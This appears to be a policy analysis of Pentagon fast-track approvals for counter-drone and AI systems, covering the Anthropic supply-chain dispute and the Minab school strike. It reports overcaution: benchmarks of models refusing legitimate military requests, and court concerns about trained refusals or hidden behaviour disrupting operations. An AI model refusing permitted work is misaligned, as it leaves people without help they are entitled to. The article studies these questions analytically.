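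Three phrases in these rules are open to interpretation. "Manageable" is not a level in the risk matrix, so one official might use it for a Medium risk and another for a Serious one. An approval can be interim, conditional or time-limited, so it need not have an end date. "Use case" could mean defending any base, or only a base surrounded by open fields. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Matt Ross, Joint Interagency Task Force-401 Commander*, Ross, the task force's director, said that some options that suit a battlefield do not suit the United States. A safety review from a desert outpost should therefore not count for a base beside a town, even if the launcher and software are identical. Requiring each use case to specify the distance to the nearest houses and the local air traffic would prevent the review from being reused this way.

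### The case for counting delay, and the case against

Troops who lack a defence against drones can die while officials are still evaluating one. In the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, Ross complained that people talk about the risk of action and asked them to consider "the risk of inaction". Before the memorandum, if an official approved an interceptor and it shot down an ambulance helicopter, investigators would find the official's signature. But if the official delayed the request and a drone hit the barracks, there might be no record of it. Being cautious was therefore safer for an official's career, even when it got people killed.

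Delay can also lead to civilian deaths. Suppose a base defends itself against drones with a gun whose shells land in a nearby village, and a new interceptor would catch the drones in nets instead. Shells would keep landing in the village while the interceptor was under review. Autonomy can also take soldiers out of danger altogether. Ross told CTC at West Point about machines that could clear a path through enemy obstacles without putting service members at risk.

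The undetected drone that killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba gives the argument some support. A better sensor might have saved them, though a new interceptor would not have, and sensors are the equipment that the memorandum frees from extensive review.

The objection is that the new rules overcorrect, making it much easier for an official with many requests and little time to approve than to refuse. A refusal needs signed reasons, but neither the Pentagon's release nor ExecutiveGov's account mentions written reasons for an approval. The system-safety rules do require the programme manager to document who accepted the risk, but that doesn't explain why the benefit justifies it. Under an interim approval, part of the documentation comes after troops have started using the weapon.

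The task force's position makes this worse. Its job is to get counter-drone equipment into use quickly, yet it also receives the refusals and keeps the shared hazard assessments on which later approvals depend. If the first assessment misses a hazard, every service that reuses it misses the same one. Five separate reviews would not be fully independent, since the reviewers would look at much of the same data, but one reviewer might ask about the village. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, examines how far the services follow the task force's policy on testing, buying and using these systems. That is useful, but it checks compliance more than the policy itself.

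Leaving delay out of the record would bring back the old bias. A better approach would be to ask for the same page of reasons whether the decision is to wait or to use the system early, with estimates of the deaths from each choice side by side.

### When waiting costs more lives

Suppose engineers have built a new interceptor for a base abroad, but full testing will take another six months. Four attack drones a month get past the existing defences, and each kills 0.5 people on average. The interceptor would stop 80% of them. Each month of waiting costs:

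*4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 lives*

The interceptor also tracks 500 friendly and civilian aircraft a month, with two people aboard each on average. If it shoots down one in 1,000 of them by mistake, each month of early use costs:

*500 × 0.001 × 2 = 1 life*

Early use is better by 0.6 lives a month. The costs would be equal if the interceptor shot down one aircraft in 625.

Now put the same interceptor at a base in the United States. Vincent reports that drone incursions there have raised fears of surveillance and reconnaissance, which is a serious problem but does not kill anyone directly. If a drone attacks the base about once in eight years, the answer changes completely:

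| | Base abroad | Base at home |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per month | 4 | 0.01 |
| Lives lost per month by waiting | 1.6 | 0.004 |
| Lives lost per month by early use, at one wrong attack per 1,000 aircraft | 1 | 1 |
| Error rate at which the costs are equal | 1 in 625 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Error-free trials needed to show a lower rate with 95% confidence | About 1,900 | About 750,000 |

A determined test team could run 1,900 trials, at least partly in simulation with real radar recordings, but nobody will run 750,000 realistic ones. The commander at home would do better to start with something that cannot kill a pilot, such as a jammer or a net, or to require a person to identify each target by eye. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November federal agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on dealing with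 such drones.

The length of the delay does not appear in the comparison. Waiting twice as long doubles the losses on both sides, so it raises the stakes without changing which choice is better. It matters far more whether anyone finishes the tests once the weapon is in use. Suppose the six months of testing at the base abroad would uncover a fault, and fixing it would cut the error rate to one in 10,000, or 0.1 deaths a month. Over five years, leaving aside the drones that get through whatever the army decides:

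| Choice | Deaths in the first 6 months | Deaths in the next 54 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the interceptor now and finish the tests | 6 | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| Wait for the tests | 9.6 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Use the interceptor now and never finish the tests | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The first choice supports Hegseth's case for interim approvals. His critics fear the last, which differs from the first only in what happens after the approval.

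The attack rate comes from intelligence reports, and staff can revise it as the war changes. The error rate is harder to estimate because it has to be the rate for that base's air traffic, and before the tests it is mostly a guess. If the 500 aircraft carried 20 people each, the interceptor would have to make fewer than one wrong attack per 6,250 aircraft to justify early use abroad. The calculation also gives equal weight to a pilot, a villager and a soldier. An official who counted only soldiers on the base would find early use better at any error rate.

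### What the auditors found

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for the US Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on six tenets that the deputy secretary issued in 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

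The auditors asked ten Pentagon components, including the armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The projects included software that recognises targets automatically. The answers were mixed:

- Six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. The other four had not.
- Four reported that the project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets.
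- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The other seven expected monitoring.

The four teams that reported no risks may be more worrying than the six that news reports treated as the bad news, because a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. KJZZ notes, however, that some projects were at an early stage. The three uncertain answers matter most for the calculation above, because if nobody monitors a system, the army is in the situation described in the table's last row and won't find out.

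The survey ran from June to August 2025, too early to measure the effects of the January strategy, and GAO cautioned that the ten cases do not represent the whole department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher.

The staffing findings do not depend on the sample. The Pentagon had authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the Pentagon had moved the division's parent office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*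 (2026) reports that the working council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

Some components had problems that more staff alone would not solve. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work happens. The Air Force reported that too little information was available about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An official who signs for such a model has to rely on tests of how it behaves.

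The Pentagon agreed to GAO's recommendations to charter the council and act on the division's staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October. GAO presented its advice as a way to go faster, since troops adopt a system more readily when they have reason to trust it. Adding reviewers can also reduce delay. If eight requests arrive each month and two reviewers can each finish three, the backlog grows by two a month. A 30-day deadline only moves that backlog to the secretary's office or tempts the reviewers to skim. A third reviewer would raise capacity to nine requests a month, enough to clear the backlog gradually.

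### Testing before and after approval

The Pentagon also cut staff at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently assesses whether weapons work as intended in realistic conditions and should catch what programme managers miss. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The order projected savings of $300 million a year. Legis1, summarising another GAO report, counted 173 affected weapon programmes. A staff of 30 would have nearly six programmes each, compared with one or two each for a staff of 126. Staffing later recovered in part.

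Congress created the test office by law, so the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it. The cut to its staff shows that a requirement can remain in law while the people who carry it out leave. A drafter who relies on independent testing should therefore specify a minimum number of qualified staff as well as the duty to test.

On paper, the testing rules for AI have become stricter. The software rule of September 2026 also requires components to set risk requirements for each use of AI and verify before deployment that it meets its performance benchmarks. They must then monitor those benchmarks continuously while the system is in operation (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), so "don't know" is no longer an acceptable answer to the auditors' question about monitoring. The task force also adopted standard test guidelines for counter-drone equipment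 in March, which should make it easier for one service to judge whether another's results apply to its own bases.

Continuous monitoring is harder for a weapon than for office software, because the weapon does not record its mistakes as mistakes. If an interceptor destroys a light aircraft that it labelled a drone, its log shows a successful engagement. Somebody has to inspect the wreckage, or at least compare the log with flight plans and reports of missing aircraft, and pass the result to the engineers. An interim approval could name the office responsible for this and expire on a set date, perhaps after 90 days, unless that office has reported. If troops are under attack on day 90, the official could renew the approval, but would have to sign again knowing whatever the first three months had revealed.

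## When the supplier's safety limits conflict with the military's

An official who renews an approval assumes the software will stay available and behave as it did in the tests. Much of the newest software comes from commercial AI developers, who attach conditions to its use. In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove two such conditions from its terms with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic refused, saying it would not knowingly supply a product that "puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". The next day Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the company's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops".

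### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic let the Pentagon use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It reportedly ran inside the Maven targeting software. The terms prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

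Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). This definition is narrower than the Pentagon's. Under Directive 3000.09, the interceptor beside the village is autonomous because it selects its targets, but a sergeant can cancel its launches, so a human is not entirely out of the loop. Amodei's description also excludes a program that ranks 300 buildings for officers to approve. Anyone who copied Anthropic's limit into a rule would need to decide whether it covered supervised weapons.

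### From "any lawful use" to the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

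Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, pointing out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

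The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even in unrelated work. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed that wider ban. Hegseth signed formal designations, dated 3 March, under two laws.

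The negotiations had not quite ended on 4 March, when Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, emailed Amodei that they were "very close". The blogger thezvi quotes the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*. The only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with", apparently in the clause on surveillance. The original wording arguably requires a law that allows the use, whereas a use that no law mentions can still be "in accordance with" the law.

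### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the laws behind the designations send challenges to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The military's own supply-chain law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
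| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
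| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In the Northern District of California case, Judge Rita Lin held that the law the military relied on was aimed at covert acts, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum assessing the risk, written by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide that assessment. Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures, but the record did not show that he had. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier.

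The D.C. Circuit read the law more broadly. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that the company did so with "noble intentions". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority read the law as concerning what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

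Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that contractors would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official threat to national security. Her objection is strong because every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat almost any AI supplier as a risk, and the label would be of little use for identifying dangerous suppliers.

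The exclusion remains in force despite the California ruling, which covers only the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

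The dispute combined three questions that require different evidence: whether Claude could safely control a weapon, who may set limits on a weapon's use, and whether troops can depend on a supplier that sets such limits. Neither court had to decide the first question.

### Is the model reliable enough?

Amodei told Michael in an email that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. He later argued, in February, that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but he did not rule out such weapons permanently. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

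The Pentagon can reasonably answer that its own tests exist to settle this. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic trials of any autonomous weapon, and a developer's opinion of a general model does not establish how a particular weapon would perform with it. But this answer relies on the directive and the system-safety standard, which are policies that the Pentagon can change or waive. If a later edition of either removed a restriction, a contract that allows "any lawful use" would allow the lawful uses it had barred.

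A weapon can be lawful and still be dangerous. The hypothetical loitering munition, with ten fatal errors expected in 5,000 launches, might well pass a legal review because the law of war sets no maximum error rate. Amodei made a similar argument about surveillance, noting that the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

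There is little public evidence of how reliably Claude would identify targets. Anthropic has not published a wrong-target rate for Claude in a weapon, and the Pentagon did not produce one in court. Government customers' praise for Claude's performance does not show how well it would identify targets without supervision. Ordinary system-safety practice requires the people who want to field a weapon to produce evidence that it is reliable. The lack of data is therefore a reason to test Claude before using it this way, but it does not show that Anthropic's limit should be permanent.

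### Who sets the limits?

The Pentagon's argument about authority applies however well Claude works. Voters choose a president, who appoints the officials who run the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a supplier can forbid a lawful use, the military's options depend on private preferences that voters cannot change and the next supplier may not share. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations.

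Amodei agreed that "the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions". In a later statement, Anthropic distinguished between operational decisions, which it left to the military, and its limits on "high-level usage areas". That distinction works for a fixed ban, which planners know about months ahead, but less well for exceptions. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception. If so, the company would have been deciding about a particular operation, perhaps with missiles already in the air. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but offering exceptions by telephone would still have been bad for both sides.

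The argument that elected officials should set the limits supports the government's right to refuse Anthropic's terms. Anthropic accepted that right when it offered to help move the work to another supplier. The Pentagon needed more than this, but the argument doesn't establish that a company must sell its product for every lawful purpose, or that a company becomes a security threat by declining. Under the same argument, Congress could write both of Anthropic's limits into law, and they would then bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself.

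### Can troops depend on the supplier?

A staff that has planned around a tool may be worse off than one that never had it. If a model stops working during an attack, soldiers can die while they look for another way to do its job. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a tool will keep working. Thayer is a lawyer who also filed a brief supporting the government.

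The Pentagon first said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what soldiers ask it. The government did not rebut this. It then argued that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but tests can miss rare behaviour. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse one request in every 1,000. The chance that 300 random trials would include no refusal is:

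*0.999³⁰⁰ = 74%*

So the concern has some basis. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July hearing called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque". That is true of every large developer's models, and a rival's model with an accidental fault of the same frequency would pass those trials just as often. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a loss of trust in the company.

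Two incidents are relevant to that trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The second incident began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas military operation. RedState reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Nobody from Anthropic tried to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

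The appeals court gave these incidents more weight than the California court did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court cited past refusals even though Anthropic had later resolved them. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training. The incidents are evidence that refusals happen and cause delays, but only weak evidence that the company would sabotage a military system.

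Removing Claude also interrupts supply, although a 180-day schedule is much safer than a sudden loss. Contract terms could deal with most of this risk. A supplier could promise to leave an approved version in place for a fixed period, give notice before ending support, and disclose every kind of request it has trained the model to refuse. These terms would protect troops who rely on the model, whether or not the contract also banned its use in autonomous weapons.

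### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Hegseth had made an "any lawful use" clause compulsory in AI contracts, so OpenAI's deal presumably includes one. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked. He was criticising a competitor and later apologised for the message, so his remark is poor evidence of what the layer does.

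A contract limit does not by itself stop the software. Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy on Claude Gov, where monitoring recorded risk scores but could not intervene, and the company could not see the scores. A safety layer that blocks requests would act at once, possibly in the middle of an operation. A supplier that accepts every lawful use but controls such a layer could therefore interrupt a mission more easily than one with a written ban. Letting soldiers switch the layer off would give them more certainty but restrain them less. An official comparing suppliers should ask who controls the layer, what it blocks and whether a commander can override it.

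### How often models refuse

Two groups of researchers have measured refusals of legitimate military requests, with very different results. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions, which they chose partly because models were likely to refuse them. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged whether the tested model had refused, deflected the question or lacked the information. The table shows results for six of the 31 public models the researchers tested.

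| Model | Developer | Answered | Deflected | Blank response | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 66.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 46.6% | 6.5% | 12.8% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 42.1% | 12.8% | 0% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 38.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 1.8% | 0% | 0% | 98.2% |

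The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. However, one of EdgeRunner's own models refused 96.7% of the questions. The researchers did not test Claude Gov or any other model that a large developer had adapted for the Pentagon. The results still show that a company's contract terms are a poor predictor of how often its public models refuse. An OpenAI model refused nearly three times as often as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even though OpenAI had reached a deal.

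*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics rules. One question asked when a unit may attack a target if it expects 15 civilian casualties. Reviewers had screened the questions to avoid violence, so that a keyword alone would be less likely to trigger a refusal. The highest refusal rate for any model was 1.7%, or nine questions, and most models refused none.

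The refusal rate in ordinary staff work depends on the mix of requests, so neither figure measures it. Suppose a staff sends a model 1,000 requests, of which 20 resemble the veterans' questions. If the model refuses 95% of those 20 and none of the rest, it will refuse 19 requests, or about 2% of the total. The staff may find the model very dependable for months, until an attack leads them to send mostly requests like those 20 and the model refuses most of them.

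Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in the multiple-choice test. Even the best models, which refused no questions, averaged 95.4% and so got about one question in 20 wrong. An officer who receives a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but has no such warning when a model confidently gives a wrong answer about the rules of engagement.

### When a refusal is the safe answer

Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure because it leaves the operator without help. That is fair for their questions, which all have a lawful answer. In a weapon, the same refusal could either cause harm or prevent it. Suppose a model in an air-defence battery declines to confirm that a track is hostile. If the track is a missile heading for the barracks, the refusal endangers the troops, and force-protection staff would call it a hazard. If it is an airliner, the refusal prevents an unintended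 engagement and may save hundreds of passengers.

The refusal rate does not distinguish between these cases. Suppose a staff submits 1,000 proposed targets to a model, 20 of them misidentified, and the model refuses 50:

- If it refuses at random, it stops about one wrong strike and holds up 49 correct ones.
- If it refuses mainly when the identification is doubtful, it might stop 15 wrong strikes and hold up 35 correct ones.

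Both models refuse 5% of targets, but only the second is much of a safeguard. Some refusals in the multiple-choice study looked more like the first model's, because words such as "engage" appeared to trigger them regardless of what the question was about.

Both groups of researchers set out to test only legitimate requests. Their tests can therefore measure how much legitimate work refusals block, but not how much harm they prevent, and a model that would help with any order would get a perfect score. A test for military use should also include unlawful orders and mistaken targets, and report separately how many of those the model stops and how many proper requests it blocks. The unit also needs a rehearsed way to continue without the model when it refuses, such as passing the decision to an officer who can see the original sensor data.

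## The Minab school strike as a test of the choices

Giving an officer access to the original images prevents a mistake only if somebody looks at them. On 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American targeting data listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, part of Iran's most powerful military force, although commercial satellite images had shown play markings on the ground since 2018.

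The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Its main sources are officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry and asked not to be named. Video and satellite images support its account of what hit the school and what the site looked like, but almost everything about what happened inside the American command comes from unnamed sources.

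The death toll is not final either. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 15 six-year-olds. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which dates the wall between the school and the base to 2013–16. Bloomberg's account covers most of what followed.

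| When | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 2017 | Builders finish the walls and entrances that separate the school from the base | Commercial satellite images |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and play markings are visible from above | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes and logs remarks in a system with no link to the main intelligence database | Unnamed officials |
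| 2019–26 | The main database, which informs targeting, still lists a Revolutionary Guard facility | Unnamed officials |
| Late February 2026 | The site goes into the Maven software with other possible targets and becomes a recommended target for the first day | Unnamed officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | UN investigators and unnamed officials |

The analyst was right in 2019, but the remarks were put where the people choosing targets would not see them. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, then used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data to produce the coordinates, according to a New York Times report cited in ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

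NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites another New York Times report, from June, that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. This is hard to explain, because commercial images from 2018 showed the school, so images from 2019 should have too. The official images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the school may have been visible without anyone recognising it. Newer or better images would fix the first two problems, but the third would require better-trained analysts.

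The Trump administration wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this demand for speed left less time to finalise the targets. But the school was a fixed building whose use had changed about ten years earlier, so analysts had years to correct the entry for Minab, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when the attacker chose to launch the operation.

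Three sources told CNN that senior officers bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed re-verifying, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that the officers did so for "expediency", and that CNN's sources thought this led directly to the strike.

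### Who was supposed to check the data

Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs and helps staff choose targets and coordinate strikes. Some personnel at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who told Bloomberg about this did not make clear why the personnel expected it.

Palantir rejects that responsibility. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence ...", and there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often develop understandings that differ from the contract. If that happened here, the staff relied on a check that no one had agreed to provide.

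After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that a software check was feasible, but judging how well it works also requires knowing how many anomalies it misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date and staff who check by hand find half of them, leaving ten. If the staff stop checking because they trust the new function, and it finds 90%, two remain. If it finds only 30%, 14 remain, which is more than with manual checks. The contract should therefore require a minimum detection rate, and testers can measure the actual rate by planting stale entries.

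The Pentagon also had specialists who could have checked the site. After the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021, CIVIC (2021) called for changes to American targeting policy. The Biden administration built up staff for civilian harm mitigation, which means reducing harm to civilians further than the law requires. In recent years these specialists had come to review planned targets routinely. They mapped the civilian surroundings, assessed whether noncombatants were present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike.

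Hegseth dismantled most of these units. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and Central Command's team from ten to one. The Economist reported a smaller cut at Central Command, to a third of the team's former strength, according to Hvylya's *Hegseth slashes Pentagon civilian protection staff by 90%*. The figures may refer to different dates or count different posts. The Economist found the heaviest losses among planners and in the cells that run strikes, where staff are supposed to notice when conditions around a target have changed. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told ProPublica that the department's civilian-protection centre was left with "no mission or mandate or budget". Members of Congress have warned that the administration may be breaking the law, according to Rose (2026) in *Hegseth “defunded,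 impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the group out of planning and operations. Restoring the posts would not have guaranteed a review, because no rule required planners to consult the specialists.

### What the UN mission found

In September, the three independent experts on the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, set up in 2022 by the Human Rights Council, reported to the Council on the strike. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes their finding that the second missile hit the upper floor, where children had moved after the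 first hit the floor below.

The experts found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, and thought it was clearly identifiable as civilian. They found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They reached the same conclusion about a second strike that day, on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.

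The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg instead traced the error to the old database entry. Both accounts could be true if someone reported a commander at the base and the old entry made the school look like part of it. But that new report would also have given analysts a reason to check the site again.

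The finding of a war crime depends on what the attackers knew. The mission concluded that they were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is more serious than negligence. A planner who trusts a database entry without any reason to doubt it may only be careless, but a commander who attacks knowing that many entries are years old is taking a conscious risk. CNN's sources support the second description, although they described warnings about old intelligence in general, and nobody has shown publicly that a commander knew of any doubt about this building.

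The experts could not examine the Pentagon's files to settle that question. Shalev reports that Washington left three letters from them unanswered. They had no access to Iran either. UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records their chair, Sara Hossain, telling the council that their findings captured only part of the violations. They have strong evidence of what the missiles hit but weaker evidence of who in the American command knew what.

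The duty to verify a target extends beyond the last officer who approves it. Lawfare quotes the view that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels, because senior commanders can order measures that junior ones cannot. At Minab, a targeting officer may have been unable to delay the first day's attacks until analysts had checked the old entries, but a superior could have.

The American government rejected the report without answering its main points. Gulf News quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly as saying that only Iran's government had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had left the council over what it considered anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians", but the mission had accused the attackers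 of recklessness, not deliberate murder.

President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. Shalev reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had already conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

### The unpublished investigation

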